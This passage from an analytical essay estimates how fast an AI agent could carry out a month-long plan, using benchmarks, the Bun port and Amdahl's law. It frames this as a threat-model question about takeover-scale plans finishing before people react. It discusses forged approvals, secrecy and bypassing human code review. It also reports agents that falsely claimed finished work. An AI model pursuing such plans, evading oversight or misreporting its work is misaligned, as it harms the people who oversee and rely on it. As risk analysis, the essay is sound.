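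The game results are weak evidence of how long a month-long plan would take, because few of its steps have a ten-second deadline. They are more relevant to steps that involve dealing with people live, such as a phone call or a negotiation, where an agent that is 8.5 times faster at preparing a report may be several times slower at replying.

### Finishing fast and finishing correctly

Measured speeds usually cover a single run, whether or not its answer is right. If someone can tell that the answer is wrong, the agent can try again, but each attempt takes time. An agent that is 8.5 times faster but succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, which lowers its speedup *k* to about 4.3, not counting the time spent checking answers.

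In scientific image analysis, it can be hard to tell how much sooner agents finish whole tasks. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) contains 16 tasks rebuilt from published biological studies, each with the original microscope images and the study's reported result. The 13 combinations of agent and model tested had median times of 7 to 42 minutes. Agents did well on routine two-dimensional tasks, such as counting cells. On some tasks with a third dimension or a time axis, none of the six agents run on GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 0.19 out of 1.

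In 40% of cases, the same agent's scores on the same task differed by more than 0.2 across three attempts. Taking longer didn't help. Runs that scored below 0.1 took twice as long as successful ones, and in the 70 cases where the three runs differed, the longest was the best only 20 times. An expert graded the method in 20 runs without seeing the correct answers, and the grades had almost no relation to whether the result was right. With one combination, nine runs delivered output files that scored below 0.1, and in all nine the agent ended by claiming that the work was complete.

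Pan and colleagues didn't time people on these tasks, so their work gives no value for *k*. It is still relevant to plans made of many dependent steps, because an analysis finished in ten minutes saves little if the next month's worth of work depends on a wrong number from it.

Agents take longer on open research problems, but still hours rather than months. *Into the Unknown* (2026) reports on 135 attempts by nine agents at problems from 15 papers. The slowest agent, which used a version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, took a median of 19.5 hours, and the next slowest took 13.9. Both met fewer of the graders' criteria than most of the faster agents. Among runs by the same agent, neither the time taken nor the number of steps predicted quality. These comparisons are observational, so some runs may have taken longer because their problems were harder. Still, they give no reason to think that a day-long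 run does a day's worth of useful reasoning.

### The Bun port: fast agents or many agents

Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, translated it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days with Anthropic's Claude. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year to translate its 535,496 lines. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he used, so both the estimate and the account come from an interested party. But the new version has been in use since June 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports that it passed all of Bun's existing tests before release, and that 19 faults surfaced afterwards, all now fixed.

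Sumner split the job among many agents. He first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and had it write them in a file. He then ran about 50 automated workflows, each a loop in which some instances wrote code and others reviewed it. When he first ran the loop on all 1,448 files, the instances were running commands within two minutes that set aside or erased one another's changes. He banned those commands and divided the work among four groups of 16 instances, each group with its own copy of the project. For most of the 11 days, he watched the output and corrected the loops.

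Finishing the port in 11 days instead of a year is about 33 times as fast. To estimate how much of that came from the model's speed, suppose the small team is four people each working 2,000 hours a year, or 8,000 human-hours in total. Anthropic says the port used 690 million output tokens, which one instance would need about 3,630 hours to write at Opus 5's standard speed. Each hour of one instance's writing therefore replaced about 2.2 human-hours. The 11 days contain only 264 hours, so the port needed the output of about 14 instances writing nonstop. Working around the clock made the port another 4.4 times as fast, since a person works only 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year.

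On these assumptions, each instance was only about twice as fast as an engineer, and the rest of the saving came from running many instances without stopping. The 2.2 is a rough estimate that would be 1.1 for a team of two and 4.4 for a team of eight. Sumner used an early version of a different model, Claude Fable 5, whose speed may not match Opus 5's. Much of the output was also review, because two instances checked every line, which a human team might not have done. At the peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute across 64 instances, or about 20 lines each. That is far below the 300 lines a minute that a model writing 50 tokens a second could produce if it only wrote code.

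Epoch AI's gotree run is better evidence about a single instance. The run took 14 hours, and an engineer would need an estimated 80 to 680 hours for the same work, so *k* is between 6 and 49. The project was about a thirtieth the size of Bun.

### Could one instance have done it?

The table shows how long the writing alone would take if one instance wrote everything itself at the speeds available in 2026. It includes a smaller port that Anthropic describes in the same article. Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic's Labs group, used hundreds of agents over a weekend to turn a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript.

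| Speed of the one instance | Bun port, 690 million tokens | Krieger's port, 27 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 52.8 tokens a second (Opus 5, standard) | 151 days | 6 days |
| 132 (Opus 5, fast mode) | 60 days | 2.4 days |
| 750 (GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast, at most) | 11 days | 10 hours |

At standard speed, a single instance would have needed five months for Bun. On the fastest service, it could in theory match Sumner's instances combined. These times leave out reading, which was substantial, as the provider had to process 5.9 billion input tokens afresh. But a single instance might need less text, because it wouldn't have to explain the job to new instances. Krieger's port looks feasible in one fast run, although Anthropic's figure of 27 million tokens covers only the main part of the work. Anthropic doesn't say whether that figure includes text the agents read. If it does, the writing would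 take even less time.

The engineers had good reasons to split both projects into separate runs. Sumner gave his reviewers only the changed code and told them to assume it was wrong, because an instance that has written something tends to defend it. Splitting the job made the work better as well as faster. Anthropic also says the translation could resume after an interruption, because a script checked which files existed to work out what remained. The instances shared a goal because a person had given it to them, along with the rules and the next item on the list. That doesn't show that thousands of instances would pursue a common goal nobody had assigned, as a takeover spread over many runs would require.

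The Bun project also had unusually few steps that depended on one another. Anthropic lists the conditions that suit such projects: thousands of files that agents can translate at the same time, an old program that precisely describes the new one, and a set of tests that can check the result. METR's idea of a typical long task is nearly the opposite, a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who knows the earlier work can understand. A plan to win over a committee or build a business is probably closer to METR's example.

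Even in Bun, extra copies helped with some stages much more than others. *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an article in The Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, reports that the translation took about two days, after which nothing worked. Fixing some 1,600 errors that stopped the program from compiling, or being turned into something a computer can run, took another 12 hours. Writing the code, the stage where extra copies help most, took less than a fifth of the total time. Preparing the rules, getting each command to run, passing the tests and cleaning up took most of the rest.

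Each compiler run took minutes, so Sumner barred the translating agents from using the compiler. Later, one process collected all the agents' fixes, rebuilt the program once and passed the results back. Faster thinking or more instances would not have sped up that rebuild.

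## Steps that wait on the outside world and how much they limit the saving

Each rebuild of Bun was an external clock, a process whose duration doesn't depend on how fast the agent thinks. The Bun port had few of these, and they were short. A plan that involves suppliers, officials or laboratories has more, and some last for months. Premise 2 was that most of the plan is work the agent does itself, and premise 3 was that the plan therefore takes about 1/*k* of the time people would need. Both depend on how much of the plan is waiting.

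### Kinds of external clock

| Kind of clock | What sets its length | Typical length |
|---|---|---|
| People's replies | Working hours, other priorities, trust in the sender | Seconds on a call, hours to days by email |
| Transactions and official procedures | Rules, cut-off times, queues | About a day for many bank payments, 30 days for a large US merger, nine months for the COVID mRNA vaccines |
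| Deliveries and building | Distance, manufacturing, construction | Days for a parcel, years for a large laboratory |
| Biological and chemical processes | How fast cells grow and reactions run | Days to weeks for cell cultures, months for animal experiments, years for human trials |
| Long computations | The processors and the software | Minutes to rebuild a large program, weeks or months to train a large AI model |
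| Fixed dates | The calendar | Whatever time remains |

The figures for living things and vaccines come from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to work in biology and neuroscience. The rest are typical durations rather than measurements, and any of them can easily be several times longer.

An agent loses more working time than a person does while waiting for a reply. Someone who emails a supplier at 5 p.m. and finds the answer at 9 a.m. the next day has lost no working time. An agent with a *k* of 10 has lost 16 hours, in which it could have done 160 hours of a person's desk work, about a working month. If the email goes out on a Friday and the answer comes on Monday, the wait is 64 hours. The faster the agent works, the larger the share of its run it spends on such waits.

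Rules fix the length of some official procedures. Companies planning a large merger in the United States normally have to notify the regulators and then wait 30 days before completing it. The length of other procedures depends on how quickly officials work. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months, much faster than usual, and Amodei thinks that roughly two months would arguably have been enough. If he's right, the procedure, rather than biology, accounted for most of the nine months, but no applicant could have shortened the wait by thinking faster.

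Biological waits add up because one experiment often has to finish before anyone can design the next. Suppose a project needs five rounds of cell culture, each lasting two weeks, and a scientist spends a 40-hour week planning each round, for a total of 15 weeks. An agent that plans 50 times as fast (*k* = 50) would do all the planning in four hours, but the project would still take just over ten weeks, saving about a third of the time.

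Computations run on machines, like the agent itself, but if a plan includes training a new AI model, the training may well be its longest step. Fixed dates are the least flexible, since an agent can't bring an election forward. But it can do a month's worth of preparation in the last two days before one, so a fixed date sometimes makes speed more valuable.

### What limits a very fast intelligence

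In his essay, Amodei considers how much a far more capable AI could achieve in five to ten years. He imagines a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He argues that such a system would not transform the world in seconds or days, because building hardware and running experiments take time. He also rejects the view that it would add very little.

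He compares intelligence to the other things that production needs. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots doesn't help much once it has run out of planes. He guesses that five things limit what extra intelligence can do:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, hardware and people all work at their own pace, and so does existing software.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
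- **Intrinsic complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments slow down many things that would work technically. His examples include nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and every computation that erases information needs a minimum of energy.

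Missing data and complexity can make a step fail however long the agent works, so they limit what an agent can do more than how soon it can finish. Missing data becomes a wait when someone can collect it, for instance by building a bigger particle accelerator.

A takeover-scale plan could involve shorter waits than the same project done lawfully, because a legal waiting period delays only an agent that obeys it or can't get round it. Amodei remarks that an aligned AI, one that shares the aims of the people it serves, wouldn't want to break laws or harm people to get things done. An unaligned AI might be willing to do both, though forging an approval, for example, would also give people something to discover.

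Amodei guesses that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He expects a big gain because people could have made many of the important discoveries much earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes in general. The delay was in thinking, so faster or better thinkers could have shortened it.

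He then asks why the gain shouldn't be 100-fold. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year, although both are gains of 100-fold or more. His reason is that experiments and hardware take a certain time, and researchers must repeat them a certain number of times to learn what nobody could deduce. Many projects can go through these delays at the same time, which allows 1,000 years of progress in ten, but no project can skip them. A single run that carries out one plan must wait through that plan's delays and can't average them over a thousand other projects.

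Amodei expects intelligence to get around some of these limits over time, for example by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of his essay think he still treats too many of the waits as fixed.

He has kept to this middle position since. In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei described AI's spread through the economy as "extremely fast, but not instant". Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is easy to set up, but he said large companies adopt such products many months later than start-ups do. Their lawyers have to approve the product, and someone has to change the security permissions and rewrite older software that gets in the way.

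Patel was unconvinced. He thought people blame slow adoption when the real problem is that the model can't do the job. He argued that an AI should be easier to bring into a company than a new employee, since it can read all the company's messages and files in minutes, and the company can hire copies of a model it has already vetted. His point helps separate two causes of delay. A better model would remove delays caused by an agent that isn't good enough, but it would still have to wait for a signature.

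Amodei thinks governments are even slower. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. In a takeover plan, this slowness would delay any step that needs a government's decision, but it would also give the agent plenty of time to act before the government reacts.

### Speed limits on the spread of AI

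The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much longer delays than Amodei does. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI's effects on the economy will take decades. They think the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the spread of those products through society each have their own speed limits.

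AI development is slow where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human in a few hours. Self-driving cars also learned from their own driving, which produced better data as it improved, but this took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough to try on real roads. Much of what organisations know is unwritten too, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each one. Adoption is slow because people and institutions have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines.

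These decades-long delays don't apply to a single plan. Electrification was slow because thousands of factory owners had to rebuild, whereas one agent's plan has to wait only for the people whose help it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor's case on safety doesn't depend on these delays either. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they explain that their argument about slow effects on jobs depends on the speed of diffusion, but their argument about the misuse of AI is about society's resilience.

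If a plan needs a skill that an agent can learn only by practising on real people or equipment, each attempt can go only as fast as those people or that equipment. An agent that has to win over a particular official can't practise on that official thousands of times overnight, the way AlphaZero practised chess.

They also claim that human slowness doesn't matter in most areas, because few real tasks need fast reactions or long chains of rapid calculation. Where a task does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast part and keep control of the rest. This is reasonable as a claim about reactions, but it doesn't address the single-run argument, where the agent's advantage is how much planning and desk work it could finish before anyone responded.

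### Amdahl's law and the critical path

Both essays leave open how much a given amount of waiting costs. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl gave the basic answer in the 1960s, when he was considering how much a computer gains from extra processors if they can help with only part of a program. Amdahl's law applies to any job in which one part speeds up and the rest doesn't. Let *p* be the share of the original time that the faster part took, and let that part become *k* times faster. Then the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

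1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

If three-quarters of a job speeds up by a factor of *k*, the whole job gets 3.1 times faster when *k* is 10 and 3.8 times faster when *k* is 50. It can't get more than 4 times faster, however large *k* is, because the remaining quarter takes as long as before.

Premise 3 therefore holds only if the plan has almost no waiting. For an agent with a *k* of 50 to finish even 40 times sooner than a person, the person must spend 99.5% of their time on work that the agent speeds up. In METR's month of 167 hours, that leaves about 50 minutes for waiting.

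Some of a plan's waits overlap, so they don't all add to the total time. Suppose the organiser of an event can't invite speakers until the venue confirms a date, and can't print the programme until the speakers accept. Those waits add up because each step depends on the one before. The caterers' quotes can arrive while the organiser waits for the speakers, so they add nothing to the total unless they take longer than the speakers do. Project planners call the longest chain of dependent steps the critical path, and its length is the shortest time in which anyone can finish the plan.

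The critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps, can change when the work speeds up. For a team of people, it may consist mostly of desk work, with the waits happening at the same time. Once an agent can finish the desk work in an afternoon, the critical path is usually the chain with the longest waits.

### Adding the waits to the work

A simple formula puts these ideas together:

*T* = *W*/*k* + *E*

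*T* is the wall-clock time of the run, *W* is the agent's own work in human-hours, and *E* is the total waiting time on the critical path. In the earlier example of the three caterers, *W* was 5 hours, *k* was 10 and *E* was 26 hours, so *T* was 26.5 hours. In the gotree test, *E* was zero, so the formula reduces to premise 3.

The *k* in this formula should come from timing whole tasks, like the 8.5 that Wang and colleagues measured, not from counting tokens. Those timings already include short delays, such as waiting for a screen to change, so *E* should include only the longer waits between tasks. The formula also assumes that the agent stops working during those waits. If it can do other useful work meanwhile, the run will be shorter.

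A conference might need 160 hours of desk work, such as comparing venues, drawing up a budget, writing to speakers and preparing the programme. A person working 40 hours a week would take four weeks, or 672 clock hours, to do it. The plan also includes 216 hours of waits that must happen one after another. The venue, the main speaker and a sponsor each take 24 hours to reply, a deposit takes 24 hours to clear, and the printed programmes take 120 hours to arrive.

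| Who does the work | Desk work (clock hours) | Waits (hours) | Total (hours) | Times faster than the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, 40 hours a week | 672 | 216 | 888 | 1 |
| Agent, *k* = 1 | 160 | 216 | 376 | 2.4 |
| Agent, *k* = 10 | 16 | 216 | 232 | 3.8 |
| Agent, *k* = 50 | 3.2 | 216 | 219 | 4.1 |
| Agent, *k* = 10, no waits | 16 | 0 | 16 | 42 |
| Agent, *k* = 50, no waits | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 | 210 |

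The last two rows compare the agent with a person who also has no waits and needs 672 hours.

With the waits, the agent takes more than nine days at either 10 or 50 times human speed. The faster speed saves only about 13 hours, and an infinitely fast agent would still need 216. The desk work takes up three-quarters of the person's 888 hours, so premise 2 is true of this plan in the ordinary sense of "most". Premise 3 still fails badly, because at a *k* of 50 it implies a run of less than a day.

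Most of the saving comes from working through nights and weekends, not from speed. At a *k* of 10, the agent finishes 656 hours sooner than the person. An agent working around the clock at a person's pace would save 512 of those hours and finish the conference in less than half the time, and thinking faster saves the other 144.

Using 888 hours for the person also favours the agent somewhat, because a sensible organiser would write the budget while waiting for the sponsor. If every wait overlapped with desk work, the person would finish the job in 672 hours, and the agent at a *k* of 10 would be only 2.9 times faster.

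Desk work that the agent does slowly can limit the saving as much as waiting does. An agent may write much faster than a person but click through websites more slowly, as the older models in *ClawBench* did. Each kind of work then needs its own *k*, and the times add up. If 16 of the 160 hours are spent on booking sites, where the agent works at half a person's speed, that work takes the agent 32 hours. The other 144 hours of work take it 14.4 hours at a *k* of 10. The booking work is a tenth of the total but takes more than twice as long as the rest, and faster writing won't shorten it.

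The formula also gives a rough point at which extra speed stops mattering. When *k* equals *W*/*E*, the agent spends equal time working and waiting, so even infinite speed would only halve the total from there. For the conference, this happens at a *k* of 0.74, so even an agent somewhat slower than a person would spend most of the run waiting. A plan with 160 hours of work and a single 24-hour reply reaches that point at a *k* of about 7. At a *k* of 50, the work takes 3.2 hours, but waiting for the reply brings the run to about 27 hours.

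### Faster code and later releases

The best data on what happens when AI speeds up one stage of a longer process come from software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers in the same calendar week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows how output changed for developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool.

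| Measure | Output after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and launching products. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, which measures how well one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions. As the value rises, more of one can increasingly make up for less of the other.

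A one-stage version of this kind of model shows how strict 0.25 is. If *C* is the amount of code and *H* the amount of human effort, both starting at 1 and equally important, output is

(½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. This example assumes equal weights, and the full model has several stages. But Demirer and colleagues also find in general that unlimited automation of an early stage brings a limited gain when human effort in later stages stays the same.

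The result also fits Amdahl's law. A 2.8-fold speed-up in coding would raise releases by 30% if coding had been about 36% of the work behind a release and nothing else got faster. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%.

This supports the formula less than it seems to, because Demirer and colleagues measured output, not elapsed time. A developer may be able to release a product much sooner but have no reason to release more products. Lines of code are also a poor measure of work because AI tools tend to write a lot of them, which probably inflates the first-stage gain and explains some of the drop from 17.3 to 1.3. Developers also chose whether to adopt the tools, although the comparison group should remove part of that bias. Still, the study clearly shows that a large gain at the first stage can nearly disappear by the last.

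### When people stop checking

Most software projects have to wait for human review, because one developer must normally approve another's changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The company did not limit the use of AI tools. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

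The company reached its target in the tenth month, when each active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the announcement. Total volume was 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because there were more developers, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing. If people had kept reviewing the same share of changes, with the same workload per reviewer, volume could have reached only 1.5 times its earlier level.

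Each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests, but the share that a person reviewed still fell from 89% to 68%. The share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. People wrote review comments on about 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%, while the share they approved without a comment stayed at about half.

The company got past the bottleneck by letting much of the work bypass people. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures don't capture defects, incidents or how hard the code will be to maintain.

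The gain was also uneven, with AI adoption raising output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by about 12% in older ones, where the increase wasn't statistically significant. The newer repositories used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. Still, an agent's speed in a new project is probably a poor guide to its speed in an old organisation with old systems.

Where people do keep reviewing, the wait can get longer as agents get faster. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose by 91% and the average pull request was 154% larger. In such a team, *E* depends on *k*, because every agent's output waits for the same few people and more output makes the queue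 longer.

Some companies have instead removed human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the software company StrongDM instructs its agents that "Code **must not** be reviewed by humans". Other developers insist on keeping a person accountable for every change. Following StrongDM's rule removes a wait of hours or days from every plan a company's agents carry out, including plans the company would have rejected. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about a third of changes already went through without human review.

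## Which waits better planning can shorten

The formula *T* = *W*/*k* + *E* treats the waiting time *E* as fixed because it describes a plan already chosen. A fast agent can also spend some of its thinking looking for a plan with shorter waits. People have argued since at least 2008 about how much this can shorten them.

### Kelly's objection and the replies

In his 2008 blog post *Thinkism*, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, uses the title word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He quotes a scenario in which the first smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power in a few hours, learns to design artificial proteins in a few more, and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later a courier delivers the proteins, which assemble themselves into a tiny machine that can build better ones. Kelly thinks "not much" would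 really happen the next day.

Kelly argues that nobody, however clever, could work out how cells age from the existing literature, because it lacks the necessary data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years to produce that data, and an AI can't speed up a cell's metabolism. He thinks simulation only moves the wait, because although a simulated cell can run much faster than a real one, researchers still have to check it against real cells, which live at their usual pace.

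Kelly expected AI to speed up science, so the dispute is about how much. Even the scenario he mocks consists mostly of waiting for a courier. If the AI thinks for ten hours and then waits 48, making its thinking instant would shorten the total time by only about a sixth.

A blogger replied in *Think Twice* (2013) that a superintelligence could run experiments faster, make them more efficient, do many at once and choose better ones. They granted that simulations need checking against physical experiments, but pointed out that once researchers have checked part of a simulation, they can use that part at full speed. Reusing checked parts helps a long research programme more than a single plan, which may have to include the checking and then use the result only once.

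In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity, concede that Amdahl's law applies to AI research. If a three-hour shopping trip includes two hours on horseback, a car ten times faster than the horse makes the whole trip only 2.5 times faster. Similarly, minds that think a thousand times faster than people wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. But they believe the analogy is too pessimistic, because extra thinking can replace some experiments and shorten others.

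One of their examples is the Human Genome Project, whose scientists kept finding and removing bottlenecks. They finished a fifteen-year project two years early, and mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. This is mixed evidence, because they cut only 13% from the schedule and the fast stretch came after eleven slower years. *Think Twice* cites the Second World War, which produced radar, jet aircraft and nuclear weapons within six years. The blogger guesses that innovation ran three to four times faster than before the war, but admits the figure is subjective. In both cases people thought at their normal speed, so the gains came from money, organisation and better tools.

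### Starting waits together

The simplest way to reduce *E* is to start several waits at once. The conference in the previous section had 216 hours of waits, 120 for the printed programmes and 24 each for the venue, the speaker, the sponsor and the deposit. If all five ran side by side, the waiting would take only the 120 hours needed for printing. An agent with a *k* of 50 would then finish in about 123 hours, compared with 888 for the person, which is about 7 times faster.

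The deposit has to wait for the venue's answer, and the printing has to wait for the speaker's. If the agent asks the venue, the speaker and the sponsor on the same day, and pays the deposit while the printer works, 144 hours of waiting remain. To cut that to 120, it has to order the programmes before the speaker answers.

### Acting before the answer arrives

In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern suggests that a model waiting for a reply could plan for each of the most plausible answers, then for the likely answers to its next question, and so on. It would have a well-thought-out response ready whichever answer came.

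Preparing for each plausible answer in advance removes the work that follows a reply but doesn't make the reply come sooner. At a *k* of 10, the conference includes 16 hours of desk work, so even if the agent did all of it during the waits, the total would fall only from 232 hours to 216. At a *k* of 50, the agent could save only about three hours. Planning ahead therefore saves less time the faster the agent is. The number of cases to prepare for also grows quickly, since three plausible answers to each of five successive questions make 243 combinations.

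The agent saves more time if it acts on its best guess. Suppose the speaker has an 80% chance of accepting. If the agent orders the programmes at once and reorders them if the speaker declines, they arrive after 120 hours four times out of five and after 144 hours otherwise. This leaves out the search for a replacement speaker, which takes the same time either way. The average is about 125 hours instead of 144, but one time in five the first print run is wasted.

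An agent can also skip a test by preparing for several possible results. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest taking the ten best guesses about how the world works and building a device that works under all of them. They say engineers did something similar with the GPS satellites, giving them one clock that allowed for Einstein's theory and one that didn't.

These methods work only when mistakes are tolerable. An agent that guesses wrong about a reply can throw away a print run, but it can't take back a threat or a forged document it has already sent. Acting on several guesses at once also creates more orders, messages and payments for other people to notice, which matters if the plan depends on secrecy.

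### Avoiding slow steps

An agent can avoid some waits by replacing physical steps with digital ones, as Bostrom expected a very fast mind to do. For the conference, it could publish the programme online and choose a venue whose booking software confirms dates immediately. The table applies each change in turn, assuming that the speaker accepts and the agent does no desk work during the waits.

| Plan | Waits on the critical path (hours) | Total at *k* = 10 | Total at *k* = 50 |
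|---|---|---|---|
| One wait after another | 216 | 232 | 219 |
| Send all three requests together and pay the deposit during printing | 144 | 160 | 147 |
| Order the programmes before the speaker replies | 120 | 136 | 123 |
| Publish the programme online instead | 48 | 64 | 51 |
| Book a venue that confirms immediately | 24 | 40 | 27 |

In the last plan, the agent with a *k* of 10 finishes 22 times faster than the person who took 888 hours. A person could make the same changes but would still need 672 hours for the desk work, so the agent is about 17 times faster than a well-organised person. Speed also matters more when waits are shorter. Raising *k* from 10 to 50 saves about 13 hours under every plan, which is 6% of the total time in the first plan and a third in the last.

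The plan has changed, though. The conference has no printed programme, and the agent chose the venue because of its software. Such substitutions are easy for a conference, but if a plan needs a particular official's signature, nobody else can provide it.

Dealing with machines instead of people can shorten an exchange from a day to a fraction of a second. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which computers trade with one another and a nanosecond's lead can win most of the trades. Laboratories are also starting to take orders by computer. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that in March 2026 the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks opened a laboratory to which researchers anywhere can submit experiments, from $39 a run. This saves an agent some correspondence, but the experiment takes as long as before. Similarly,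 banks' computers could settle most payments instantly, but a deposit still takes a day to clear because of the bank's rules.

### Learning more from less data

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a good enough thinker often finds the answer in earlier observations. Einstein's theory of gravity, general relativity, had its first test on new data during the 1919 solar eclipse. They say careful thinkers already had good reason to believe it, because it correctly described a feature of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong.

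Yudkowsky had made a much bolder claim years earlier in a short story, *That Alien Message*. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal disputes this. Two apples half a metre apart do attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder, so no webcam could detect the attraction. The video would fit simpler theories equally well, such as that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment to measure the attraction between two objects, including a 160-kilogram ball and a cage to keep out draughts.

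titotal accepts that an AI could work out the laws of physics "way, way faster" than people did from the same information, but not without the experiments. The Mercury example is consistent with this. Einstein's theory could pass a test without new data because astronomers had tracked the planet precisely for a very long time. *Think Twice* reports that half the people in one study recognised Napoleon from a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, but they must have seen his portrait before. Thinking can replace an experiment when someone has already collected the right data, so an agent's plan gains most in well-studied fields.

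When the data don't exist, careful thinking can still reduce the number of tests. The best possible yes-or-no test rules out half of the remaining possibilities on average, so finding the right one among a billion takes about 30 tests in a row. If each test rules out only a quarter, it takes about 72. Choosing better tests therefore cuts the wait by more than half, but the experimenter still has to run about 30 rounds.

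Those rounds can overlap if the experimenter knows all the questions in advance. For example, an experimenter who could number the billion possibilities in binary and test each of the 30 digits separately could run all 30 tests at once and wait for only one round. Rounds have to run in sequence when one result determines the next question, as often happens in research on something nobody understands yet.

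*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a robot mixed dyes to match a target colour. A language model choosing the mixtures reached the target in fewer rounds than Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method that uses the results so far to choose the next experiment. Mixing dyes is a simple problem, so the result is weak evidence of how many rounds a model would save in biology.

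### A laboratory directed by GPT-5

In a larger case, staff at OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks used OpenAI's GPT-5 model to direct an automated laboratory in Boston, aiming to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This technique produces proteins in the contents of broken-open cells, so nobody has to grow living cells for each test. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the procedure in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 chose the ingredients for plates of tiny reactions, and software rejected designs the laboratory couldn't carry out. Robots then mixed and incubated the reactions and measured how brightly each one glowed, which showed how much of a green test protein it had made. GPT-5 analysed the results and designed the next round.

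After six rounds, the best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. The project took six months and tested about 36,000 mixtures. The last three rounds took two months, which some accounts give as the length of the whole project.

A faster GPT-5 would have saved at most about six hours of the six-month project. Scientific American reports that it took about an hour per round to analyse the data and propose new experiments. The reactions usually incubated for 20 hours, or up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. Six rounds of 21 hours come to 126 hours, just over five days. Six months is about 4,400 hours, so analysis and incubation together took only about 3% of the project.

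Human work and the laboratory's limited capacity probably account for much of the rest. The first round alone had 146 plates, and the robots may not have been able to run them all at once. Smith and colleagues report that Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' instructions, loaded and unloaded materials, and changed the chemical solutions when identical reactions gave very different results. The staff also bought ingredients from GPT-5's list, though suppliers didn't sell most of the enzymes on it, and improved the DNA and the cell extract. The first three rounds took about 40 days each and the last three about 20.

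This supports Yudkowsky and Soares in one respect, since most of the waiting had nothing to do with biology. A laboratory with enough robots and well-stocked shelves could in principle have finished about 35 times faster without speeding up any reaction. But people would have had to buy the robots and stock the shelves before the run began. The laboratory would also still have needed the 20 hours of incubation, the part Kelly had in mind, and cell-free synthesis is unusually quick for biology.

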